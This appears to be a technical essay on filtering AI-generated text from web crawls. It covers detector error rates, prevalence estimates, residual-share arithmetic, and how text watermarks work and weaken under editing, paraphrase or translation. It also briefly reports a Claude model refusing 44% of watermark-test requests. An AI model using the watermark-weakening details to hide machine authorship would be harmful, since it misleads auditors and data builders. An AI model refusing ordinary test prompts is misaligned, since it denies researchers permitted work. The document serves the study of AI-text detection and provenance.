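A better detector removes most of the false positives. Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the old pages it checked, but it missed about 13% of the AI texts in RAID and 29% of the non-English AI texts, far above the 0.34% miss rate its developers report.

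Pangram, the better detector, is also expensive. Jabarian and Imas put its price at about 2.3 cents per passage in 2025. A Common Crawl snapshot has on average 1.6 billion pages with enough text to score, so screening a snapshot at that price would cost very roughly $36 million. Open Pangram scored about 30 pages a second in the web study. At that speed, screening a snapshot would take about 610 days on one such set-up, or about six days on a hundred of them.

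A builder with a modest budget can set the threshold on old pages instead of benchmark text:

1. Take captures from before 2022 of the same sites, or at least the same kinds of site, as the new text.
2. Extract the text with the same software.
3. Run the detector and find the threshold that flags an acceptable share of these pages, separately for each language group and length.
4. Measure sensitivity again at the new threshold, because it will have fallen.

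The result applies to human text from before 2022, so it doesn't show whether the detector flags today's writers more often, since they may have picked up habits from chatbots. Old pages may also make a detector seem more accurate than it is if its developers trained it on some of them as examples of human writing.

### AI-edited text has no clean label

The error rates so far assume that each text is either human or AI. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to change the user's own text. Much of what people now publish is therefore a mix of human and AI writing that doesn't fit either category.

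A mixed text is easy to label if a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, because every word has one author. But if a chatbot paraphrases a person's draft, the chatbot's words express the person's ideas. Thai and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to label any word or sentence in such a text "human" or "AI".

EditLens therefore predicts how much AI changed a text instead of who wrote it. The amount of change is easier to define, but it depends on the measure. For example, if a chatbot deletes half of an essay and changes nothing else, the phrase-matching method counts no edits, because every remaining phrase matches the original. When Thai and colleagues asked three experienced annotators which of two revisions contained more AI editing, the measures agreed with them only moderately well.

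A single score also doesn't show how the AI's edits were spread through the text. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the total amount of AI editing by multiplying scope, the share of the text edited, by intensity, how heavily that share was edited. An essay with one fifth almost completely rewritten (0.2 × 0.9) gets the same total as one with light edits nearly throughout (0.9 × 0.2). A builder could cut the rewritten fifth from the first essay but couldn't cut the light edits from the second. *MixDetect* therefore scores each word. It also found that the total falls when a person edits AI text, so a middling score can mean either that AI polished a human draft or that a person polished an AI draft.

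AI editing leaves fewer traces than AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that the traces of editing include more frequent use of certain words. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times.

Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing a definition of human text. For the best EditLens models, a cut-off of about 0.04 best separated untouched human text from everything else, while the best cut-off for separating out fully AI-generated text was 0.96 or higher, depending on the measure used in training. Someone who wants text untouched by AI needs a cut-off near 0.04, which will also discard text whose author only had a chatbot fix the spelling. The higher cut-off suits someone who will accept any text that a person composed, but it will also keep AI drafts that a person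 has reworked.

The choice of detector also affects which documents get flagged. On AITDNA, open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text, while Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which AI had written more than three-quarters. Their flag rates aren't comparable because the two detectors measure different things.

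Machine-translated text is even harder to classify. Pangram says that version 3.3 of its detector wrongly flagged slightly more human text that had been through Google Translate than the previous version did. Whether these flags are errors depends on how the collection's builder defines human text, because a person composed the original and a machine chose every word of the translation. Storing the detector's score and version with each document, instead of only a verdict, lets later users with a stricter or looser definition filter the collection again without paying to rescore it.

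## Calculating how much AI text remains after screening

Two builders can run the same detector at the same threshold and end up with very different shares of AI text in the data they keep (the residual share), because the result also depends on the share before filtering (the prevalence). Published estimates of prevalence for 2026 range from 10% to 50%, so a builder has to work out which one applies to their data.

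### Estimates of prevalence

The 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026 is a share of eligible pages, those with at least 500 characters of main text after software strips out menus and other clutter. The estimate is 32.8% for English-only pages, 17% for pages with no English, and about 6% for .edu and .gov sites. The English-only figure has risen by 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 8.1 for all eligible pages.

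Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

Other studies cover only new material. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites by the month in which the Internet Archive first stored them. They ran the longest paragraph from each English page through Pangram v3 if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, a figure they didn't correct for detector errors. In their tests Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but each length band had only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones. A perfect score on 20 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

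The highest figure in the table below comes from Graphite, a search-marketing firm. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about 50% of newly published articles are primarily AI-generated, and that this share has been flat since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), an article counts as primarily AI-generated if detectors classify most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted.

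| Source | Text counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
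| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

A broader definition of AI text can make the estimate even higher. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the marketing company Ahrefs. According to the study's title, 74% of new webpages "include AI content". A page with one AI-written paragraph could presumably count towards that figure but not towards Graphite's.

### Why two studies of English pages differ threefold

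The gap between 10% and 32.8% is surprising because both studies used Common Crawl, a month apart, and both ran open Pangram. One obvious suspect is that Pew reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for errors. If the prevalence is *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*, a detector flags

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

of all pages. Solving for *p* gives the standard correction:

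*p* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Pew's detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so *f* is about 0.01. With open Pangram's sensitivity of 0.72 on RAID, the corrected figure is 0.09 ÷ 0.71, or about 13%, so most of the gap remains.

More of the difference comes from which pages each study counts. Visokay and colleagues' estimate covers only captures with enough main text, about 58% of Common Crawl's total, while Pew describes no such minimum. If the excluded pages contained no AI text, 32.8% of the included English pages would be about 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues similarly calculate that, without text extraction, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%.

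The rest probably comes from how each study used the detector:

- **Threshold.** Pew flagged pages that scored 0.2 or more, a setting it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial model. On old English pages this gave about 1% false positives, against 4.5% at the setting in the other study. A stricter setting also catches less AI text, so 0.72 may be too high a sensitivity for Pew's version. A sensitivity of about 0.48 would bring Pew's corrected figure up to 19%.
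- **Surrounding text.** Pew gave the detector all the body text on a page. Menus and footers may dilute the signs of AI writing in an article.
- **Bilingual pages.** If Pew's English sample included pages that mix English with another language, the comparable figure for eligible pages would be about 28% rather than 32.8%.

Pew also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both detectors left most pages unflagged and agreement would have been high even by chance. If both flagged the same share, the published agreement statistics imply that about a third of the pages flagged by one weren't flagged by the other. Pew had also chosen its threshold so that the two detectors would flag similar numbers of pages.

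The higher estimate is also uncertain. The published accuracy figures for Visokay and colleagues' statistical model imply that open Pangram catches at least about 93% of AI text on recent English pages, so the model doesn't simply use the sensitivity of 0.72 from RAID. Their correction is therefore small, and the detector must have flagged about a third of the eligible English pages. If its sensitivity on those pages were 0.72, the same flags would imply a prevalence of about 43%.

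The two studies do agree that AI text is about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, and much less common on .edu and .gov sites.

A builder who extracts the main text and drops short pages should start from the higher estimate, since it applies to the pages left to screen. Pew's figure is closer to how much AI text an unprocessed crawl would contain.

### New pages have a higher prevalence

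Someone adding later text to an archive that ends in 2021 will mostly screen pages from after the cutoff, where AI text is more common than in a whole crawl, so neither the 10% nor the 24% figure applies.

Pew compares its figure of 35% with the same figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but theirs covers sites that were new in 2025, while Pew's covers pages published between December 2022 and July 2026. Pew's figure is also based only on the 10% to 15% of pages that have a date. If undated pages followed the same pattern, with 35% of pages published since December 2022 and 1% of older ones flagged, only about 26% of the July 2026 crawl could have been published since December 2022. That seems low, so newer pages without a date probably contain less detectable AI text than those with one.

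Visokay and colleagues' estimate points to a higher figure. If half of the eligible English pages were new in August 2026, about 65% of those new pages would have to contain AI text to give 32.8% overall. (The half is only an assumption, and publishers also revise old pages with AI.)

Their results are also hard to reconcile with Graphite's plateau. AI text can keep accumulating on the web while its share of new articles stays flat, but its growth should then slow, and Visokay and colleagues find that it sped up. The recent growth may be in pages that aren't articles, such as small-business pages, or detectors may be missing more of the new AI-written articles. GPTZero, which supplies one of Graphite's three detectors, says that Graphite measured error rates below 2% for each of them. Even so, the choice of detector matters a little. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*,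 an earlier edition that used a single detector, gave figures that averaged 3.3 points higher.

For new English pages, a builder should probably plan for a prevalence of 35% to 50%, and shouldn't be surprised by more.

### From prevalence to residual share

A builder, for example, screens 1,000 English pages, 32.8% of which contain AI text, using open Pangram at a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The detector misses 92 of the 328 AI pages and wrongly discards 30 of the 672 human pages. That leaves 642 human pages and 92 AI pages, so 12.5% of the 734 remaining pages contain AI text.

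In general,

residual share = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The same rule is simpler in odds. Screening multiplies the odds that a page is AI-generated by (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which is about 0.29 here. To apply this factor, a builder only needs to know the prevalence of AI text in the source.

False positives barely affect the residual share. If open Pangram made none at all, the result in the example would be 12.0% instead of 12.5%. Sensitivity matters far more. To find the sensitivity that a target residual share *r* requires, rearrange the formula:

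*s* = 1 − (1 − *f*) × [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

The table keeps the false-positive rate at 4.5%. It includes a column for 93% sensitivity because the model's figure for recent webpages may be more accurate than the RAID figure.

| Prevalence | Residual share at 72% sensitivity | Residual share at 93% sensitivity | Sensitivity needed for a 1% residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 84.9% |
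| 10% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| 24% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 96.9% |
| 32.8% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 98.0% |
| 35% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 6.8% | 99.0% |
| 75% | 46.8% | 18.0% | 99.7% |

If 35% of the text is AI-written, a detector needs a sensitivity of about 98% to reduce that share to 1%. By the bound described earlier, a detector can reach that sensitivity at this false-positive rate only if the total variation distance between AI and human text is at least 0.94.

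Choosing cleaner sources may be easier than finding such a detector. Screening that catches 72% of AI text reduces the remaining share to 1% or less only if the prevalence before screening is below about 3.3%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the prevalence was still below that level in early 2024 for pages on .edu sites (2.1%) and .gov sites (2.5%).

A low prevalence of AI text doesn't reduce the residual share much if the detector is weak. Pages with no English have about half the prevalence of English-only pages, but open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI text on its benchmark. At a prevalence of 17%, that leaves a residual share of about 12%, almost the same as for English. Visokay and colleagues treat the 36% as a lower limit, and their fitted model implies roughly 55% on recent pages, which would leave about 9%.

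Low prevalence also raises the share of flagged pages that are human-written. On .edu sites, where prevalence is 6.1%, about a third of the pages that open Pangram discards would be human-written, assuming the 2.2% false-positive rate from the old pages. For English-only pages overall, the share would be about one in nine.

### What happens as prevalence grows

The residual share grows roughly in proportion to prevalence when prevalence is low, and faster when it is high, because there is less human text to dilute the missed AI text. At 72% sensitivity, raising prevalence from 10% to 24% adds about 5 percentage points to the residual share, while raising it from 50% to 75% adds 24.

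If English-only prevalence kept rising by 10.8 percentage points a year, it would reach 50% around March 2028. AI text would then make up 22.7% of a collection screened with the same detector, up from 12.5% in August 2026. At about 52% prevalence, a screened collection would contain as large a share of AI text as the whole August 2026 crawl did before screening. Straight-line forecasts are fragile, and Graphite's plateau is a reason to doubt this one. But the calculation assumes that the detector's sensitivity stays the same, which may be optimistic if newer models write more like people.

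The amount of usable text also shrinks. At an AI-text prevalence of 32.8%, a builder has to score about 1,360 pages to keep 1,000. At 50%, the builder has to score about 1,620.

### Running two detectors

One way to raise sensitivity is to discard a page if either of two detectors flags it. On RAID, open Pangram misses 28% of AI text and Binoculars misses 27.3%. If their misses were independent, 7.6% of AI text (0.28 × 0.273) would get past both.

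But an AI text that fools one detector is more likely to fool another. If two detectors have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their errors on AI text have a correlation of *φ*, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *φ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

Visokay and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.27 for this pair on RAID. That adds 5.4 points, bringing the figure to the 13% that the pair actually missed. Text length doesn't explain the correlation, which was nearly as strong among texts of similar length. The correlation was 0.18 on co-written essays and 0.48 on another English test set.

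The counts in their study allow the same calculation for each pair:

| Detectors | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram and Binoculars | 7.6% | 13% |
| Open Pangram and Pangram 4 | 3.5% | 10% |
| Pangram 4 and Binoculars | 3.5% | 7% |

Pangram 4 alone misses about 13% of AI text. Adding open Pangram, from the same developer, lowers this only to 10%, while adding Binoculars lowers it to 7%. Two detectors built on different principles make a better pair, even if one of them is weaker.

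For English-only pages at a prevalence of 32.8%, using both open detectors in this way would cut the residual share of AI text from 12.5% to about 6.4% but raise the false-positive rate from 4.5% to about 7.4%. A builder who assumed the detectors were independent would expect a residual share of 3.9%.

The 6.4% estimate is probably too low for webpages. In the most recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged, far below its 73% on RAID. If Binoculars catches about 10% of AI pages, adding it lowers the residual share only from 12.5% to about 11.7%, and most of the text it removes would be human. Before adding a second detector, a builder should run it on pages the first detector flagged in the new crawl and check how many it also flags.

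Detectors tend to miss the same texts, which also distorts audits. Rerunning the original detector on the kept pages is useless because they have all passed it. On RAID, Binoculars catches only about 53% of the AI texts that open Pangram missed. An auditor who ran Binoculars on the pages that open Pangram let through and assumed it still caught 73% of the AI text would therefore underestimate the remaining share by about a quarter. Pangram 4's sensitivity falls similarly, from 87% to 64%.

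### The errors aren't random

The formula treats all pages alike, but a detector's errors aren't random. It lets through the AI text it scores as most human and discards the human text it scores as most like AI. Collecting more pages and screening them the same way doesn't fix this, because the detector keeps discarding the same kinds of human text.

A small false-positive rate can therefore remove a large part of one style. Suppose that 5% of human text has a polished, formulaic style, and that a detector flags 40% of it but only 2.6% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is still 4.5%. After screening, the formulaic style makes up about 3% of the human text instead of 5%. An imitation learner trained on the result would see that style much less often than people use it. (These numbers are invented, but open Pangram's false-positive rate of 28.5% on old bilingual pages shows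 how uneven the real losses can be.)

Results from Dolezal and colleagues suggest which human writing a detector might wrongly discard. Sites that Pangram v3 classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, about twice the 0.34 for other sites, and were more similar to one another in meaning. If the detector relies partly on features that go with a cheerful tone, it may discard cheerful human pages more often than gloomy ones. The researchers didn't test this, and the difference in sentiment could simply reflect how chatbots write.

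A builder can test the detector on captures from before 2022. Since almost all of those pages are human, any difference in tone, subject or language between the pages it flags and the pages it passes comes from the detector. The builder can partly correct the balance by giving more weight to the remaining pages of an affected group. If the detector discards 28.5% of human bilingual pages, for instance, each remaining page gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.715, or about 1.4. This restores the group's share, but it can't bring back a style that the detector removed entirely. It also gives the same extra weight to any AI text left in that group.

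AI text that passes screening tends to come from unusual models or unusual prompts. In Dolezal and colleagues' tests, Pangram v3 didn't detect text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two older OpenAI models that continue a text instead of answering as a chatbot. They regard this as a minor problem because few people published text from such models. It's more worrying for builders of imitation learners, which also continue text. If text from a builder's own earlier models has been published, a detector trained on chatbot prose may miss it and let it into the next dataset.

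It is hard to say whether the AI text that survives screening does more or less harm than a random sample of AI text would. It probably shifts the style of the imitation target less, since it already resembles human writing. But screening based on wording doesn't control for content, so the surviving text could still carry a chatbot's opinions.

### Do people now write more like AI?

False-positive rates measured on old pages hold for new ones only if people haven't picked up habits from chatbots since.

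Language on the web has changed. Pew counted how often pages published since ChatGPT's release use several features that chatbots favour. "AI vocabulary" in the table is a list of words such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry". The last column, calculated from Pew's figures, shows how often AI pages would have to use each feature to explain the whole rise. This calculation assumes that AI pages made up 35% of the text in early 2026 and that people wrote exactly as they did in early 2023.

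| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2026 | Rate needed on AI pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 | 21 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 | 95 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 26.0 | 52 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5 |

To explain the increase alone, AI pages would need to use these features about three to six times as often as people do. That is quite believable, so the increase could have happened without any change in human writing, though people may have changed how they write too. Use of AI vocabulary hardly changed between early 2024 and early 2026, while use of em dashes doubled, possibly because newer models write differently. Testing whether people imitate AI would require recent text independently known to be human, such as essays written under supervision.

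Detector results can't show whether a rise in flags after 2021 comes from more AI text or more false positives. In a smaller trial, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift from one crawl to the next instead of shifting only once, and the model attributed much of the recent rise in flags to false positives. Its estimate of prevalence at the end of the series then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The two versions fitted the data about equally well, so the 24% estimate depends on assuming that human writing hasn't kept moving towards AI writing since 2022.

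University and government sites offer a rough check on that assumption. People who write for them also read AI text, so if human style had changed greatly, the detector should flag more of their pages too. Pew's detector flagged 0.6% of .edu pages in early 2021 and 1.0% in early 2026. For .gov pages, the share rose from 0.4% to 0.8%. Even if false positives caused all of the rise, it was less than half a point, which suggests that any drift is modest, at least at Pew's strict threshold. But the 2026 figures come from only about 16 flagged .edu pages and 5 flagged .gov pages. Most pages on these sites may also be old, so the rise among new pages could be larger. If a quarter of the pages were new, an overall rise of 0.4 points could mean a rise of 1.6 points among the new ones.

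Individual cases are also hard to resolve. If a detector flags a page from 2019, it is almost certainly wrong, but its result for a new text may remain in dispute. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. According to Visokay and colleagues, the story's author denies using AI and nobody has reached a conclusive finding.

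Suppose the false-positive rate on new English pages has doubled from 4.5% to 9%. In the earlier example, where the detector flagged about 27% of the pages, the true prevalence would be 28% instead of 32.8%, and the residual share 10.7% instead of 12.5%. Overestimating the contamination in this way would be fairly harmless. It would be worse that the filter removed twice the share of human text without the builder noticing, mainly text by people whose writing has changed. The remaining new text would make present-day writing look more like that of 2021 than it is. That might suit a builder who wants text uninfluenced by AI, but a builder who wants to imitate how people write today would lose some of the text they set out to collect.

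## Watermarks, labels and records of human authorship

A detector relies on style, so its error rates can change whenever people or chatbots change how they write. Some evidence of authorship doesn't depend on style. An AI provider can build a hidden pattern into its output, a law can require labels on AI-generated text, and a writer can keep a record of how they wrote a text.

### How a text watermark works

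A language model picks each token from a list of probabilities, and several choices are often about equally good. A watermark uses that freedom. The best-known early scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the version with a secret key, it works like this:

1. Before each new token, the program combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
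2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. A different preceding token gives a different split.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green choice by *e*^δ.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the odds of picking a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a 50% chance becomes 88%. But if the model gives a 99% chance to one red token, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still picks that token at least 93% of the time. The nudge therefore rarely changes predictable text, so it does little harm there but also leaves little evidence of the watermark.

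Anyone with the key can test a text without running the model. The tester recreates the split at every position and counts the green tokens. If *g* of *T* tokens are green, the score is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5, and 130 of the tokens are green. A person who knows nothing about the split would use about 100 green tokens, so *z* = 30 ÷ √50, or about 4.2. The chance that a human text scores this high is between 1 and 2 in 100,000.

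Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with *z* above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They tested 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The test detected 98.4% of the passages, which had 159.5 green tokens on average. The passages it missed were mostly predictable ones, often human text that the model had memorised. When they left out the most predictable quarter, the test detected all 375 remaining passages.

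The false-positive rate holds only if the tester accounts for repeated text. If a human-written page repeats a phrase twenty times, the phrase gets the same green or red result each time, which can push the page's score over the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. This matters for web pages, where menus and notices often repeat.

### SynthID-Text

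Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces the nudge with a tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed. In each round, the key and the last four tokens determine a new score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and a random draw settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds.

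Suppose two words are equally likely in a single round, and one has a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. The word with 1 loses only if both draws produce the other word, so it wins 75% of the time. After a different run of tokens the scores may be reversed, and averaged over all possible seeds, each word still wins half the time. By contrast, the nudge in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' older scheme makes unlikely words more common, on average, than the model would have made them.

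To test a text, the key holder averages the scores of its tokens over all the rounds. The average is 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a live trial on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, about half of them watermarked. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between the two groups and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within chance. The trial is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but it didn't measure how often Google can detect it. They tested detection on small open models answering questions and allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, far looser than Kirchenbauer's threshold.

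Two of their other findings matter for web data. The watermark worked consistently across languages, whereas open Pangram caught only about a third of AI text outside English. But they note that larger and more advanced models tend to predict the next token with more confidence, which leaves less room to embed a watermark.

### How the evidence fades

The *z* formula shows how much evidence remains on a real page. The table uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues' average of about 80% green tokens for marked text and assumes 50% for the rest of the text.

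| Text tested | Average *z* |
|---|---|
| 25 marked tokens | 3.0 |
| 200 marked tokens | 8.4 |
| 200 marked tokens, one in ten replaced by an editor | 6.8 |
| 200 marked tokens of predictable text (55% green) | 1.4 |
| 200 marked tokens on a page with 800 human ones | 3.8 |
| 1,000 marked tokens | 18.8 |

The watermark in a long chatbot article should easily remain detectable after light copy-editing. The test may miss a short product description or a chatbot paragraph in the middle of a human-written page. The tester can score the page in pieces to find such a paragraph, but running more tests per page produces more false alarms unless the tester also raises the threshold.

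Editing removes more of the watermark evidence under SynthID-Text than the table suggests. In the older scheme, replacing a token spoils the scores of that token and the next one. SynthID-Text's seed depends on the four preceding tokens, so each replacement spoils five scores instead of two. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, about 81% of the tokens keep their evidence in the older scheme, compared with about 59% in SynthID-Text.

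These are calculations, and measured detection rates for edited output from today's chatbots are hard to find. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's tests showed editing can weaken its mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other text can leave no detectable mark, but gives no rates. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, conclude on theoretical grounds that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it.

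### Which providers mark their text

Google has watermarked Gemini's responses since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. By early December 2026, it listed text watermarks for every model in its support table, including models released before the EU's rules took effect. The marks apply worldwide and cover text that customers generate through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature.

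OpenAI was still holding back on watermarking in August, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026) attributed to worries about false positives and competition. In October it announced a watermark for ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, with an opt-in for developers who use its API. The company Timewell (2026) rechecked the news on 6 November and couldn't confirm that the watermark had reached users. Even a complete rollout in the EU would leave most of the world's ChatGPT text unmarked.

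Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, but that doesn't mean any particular product already marks its output. Open-weight models remain a lasting gap because whoever runs one can leave the watermark out.

Nobody can add a watermark to text that is already online, so nearly everything that ChatGPT and Claude wrote between late 2022 and the summer of 2026 will stay unmarked. Watermarks are therefore almost no help to a builder who wants to fill in the missing years of an archive that ends in 2021 or 2022. They could be more useful to someone who collects text from 2027 onwards.

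### Who can run the test

A builder also needs access to the test. Anthropic's detector was still in private preview in December 2026. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply, as could selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. A university auditor might get access, but a company that wants to clean a web crawl probably wouldn't. Screening for text from several providers would also mean sending every page to each of them, unless they share their keys.

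Without the detector, outsiders struggle to confirm even that a model marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do so for Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic had said was marked. In the test, the model writes a sentence that ends in a string of digits and then picks one of four words, such as "plums" or "kiwis". If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the word choice in the same direction, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

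None of the first ten set-ups detected a watermark. In a redesigned test, the word Fable chose most often was up to 57 percentage points more common after some digits than after others, compared with 7 and 12 points for two other Claude models that Anthropic hadn't yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unrelated model with no watermark showed a difference of 59 points in the same kind of test.

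In November, after Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, Desyatirikov tested them again. The shift on one rose from 12 to 47 points, while the other still showed no clear sign of a mark. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. I agree, mainly because the same model changed on the same prompts once Anthropic said it was marked. But auditors still have to rely on a provider to tell them how much of its output carries a mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) makes the same criticism of deployed watermarks in general, and argues that users reasonably assume the worst when nobody independent can check.

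### What a mark means

A mark shows that a model produced the wording, but a person may have written the original text. Anthropic says that proofreading, translating or summarising a human text with Claude can leave a mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a release and has Claude clean it up. A quotation from a human source can also carry a mark if Claude reproduces it in a reply.

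Whether such a mark is an error depends on how the builder defines human text, as with a detector's flags. Translation can make a mark's presence or absence misleading. If Claude translates a Polish essay into English, the translation carries a mark even though a person composed the essay. If Claude writes an English article and another program translates it into Polish, the mark may disappear even though machines wrote and translated the text.

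The absence of a mark is little help in identifying where a text came from. The text may come from a person, a model that doesn't mark its output, an older version of a model that now does, or a model whose marked output was later heavily edited.

### What the law requires

| Law | Does it cover text? | Main duty on AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Mark output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable |
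| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Yes | Add visible labels, and hidden labels in file metadata |
| California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026 | No, only images, video and audio | Add hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool |

The EU duty applied from 2 August 2026. Amendments passed that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to News Anyway's *Claude Text Watermark Embeds Invisible Pattern in AI Writing* (2026). Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

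Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost, the type of content and the state of the art. It also exempts AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. A provider can therefore leave much AI-edited text unmarked and still comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers a voluntary way to meet the duty, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. Tom's Hardware's *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images* notes that the code exempts text of under 200 tokens, or around 150 words, so most reviews and forum comments fall outside it. Some web pages would too, since the 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues used is only about 125 tokens.

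A separate EU duty requires labels that readers can see, but most AI-written pages won't need them. The duty covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a shop doesn't have to label chatbot-written product descriptions. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty also doesn't apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has properly reviewed the text.

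China's rules require labels that a data collector can read without a key. Providers must put a notice with the text itself and record the source in the metadata of files they generate. The rules encourage watermarks in the content but don't require them. The notice and metadata are easily lost when someone copies a passage into another document, or when a builder's own software strips them while extracting the main text. It makes sense to search the raw page for labels before cleaning it.

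### What a data collector gains

A watermark test has a much lower false-positive rate than a detector. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, it would wrongly discard about 48,000 human pages when screening the 1.6 billion pages with enough text in an average Common Crawl snapshot. Open Pangram, at the setting used in the web study, would wrongly discard tens of millions.

The watermark test's weakness is its sensitivity, which can't exceed the share of AI text that carries a mark. If half of all new AI text were marked and the test caught 90% of that half, overall sensitivity would be 45%. For English pages at a prevalence of 32.8%, the watermark test alone would leave a residual AI share of about 21%, worse than open Pangram's 12.5%.

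The two work better together. A detector misses AI text that reads like human writing, while a watermark test misses text that is short, predictable, edited or from an unmarked provider. If those misses were independent, running both would bring the residual share down to about 7%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because editing makes text harder for both to catch. (The 45% is also an invented figure, and too generous for any crawl from 2026.)

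The best use of a watermark may be to measure a detector's sensitivity on recent web pages, which builders have so far had to estimate from benchmarks. A researcher with access to a provider's watermark test could collect marked pages from a new crawl and count how many a detector catches. The sample would contain only text that had kept its mark, which is probably easier to detect than other AI text, and it would include some human drafts that a model had tidied. It would still be a more realistic test than the benchmarks.

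### Paying people to write

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote a text, so a builder who needs recent text that is certainly human has to look for evidence of how it was written. Recruiting writers is the obvious way to get such text, but some of them use chatbots.

In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. Using logged keystrokes and a detector trained for the task, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study covered only a few dozen summaries, and chatbots summarise well, so the figure doesn't apply to all crowd work.

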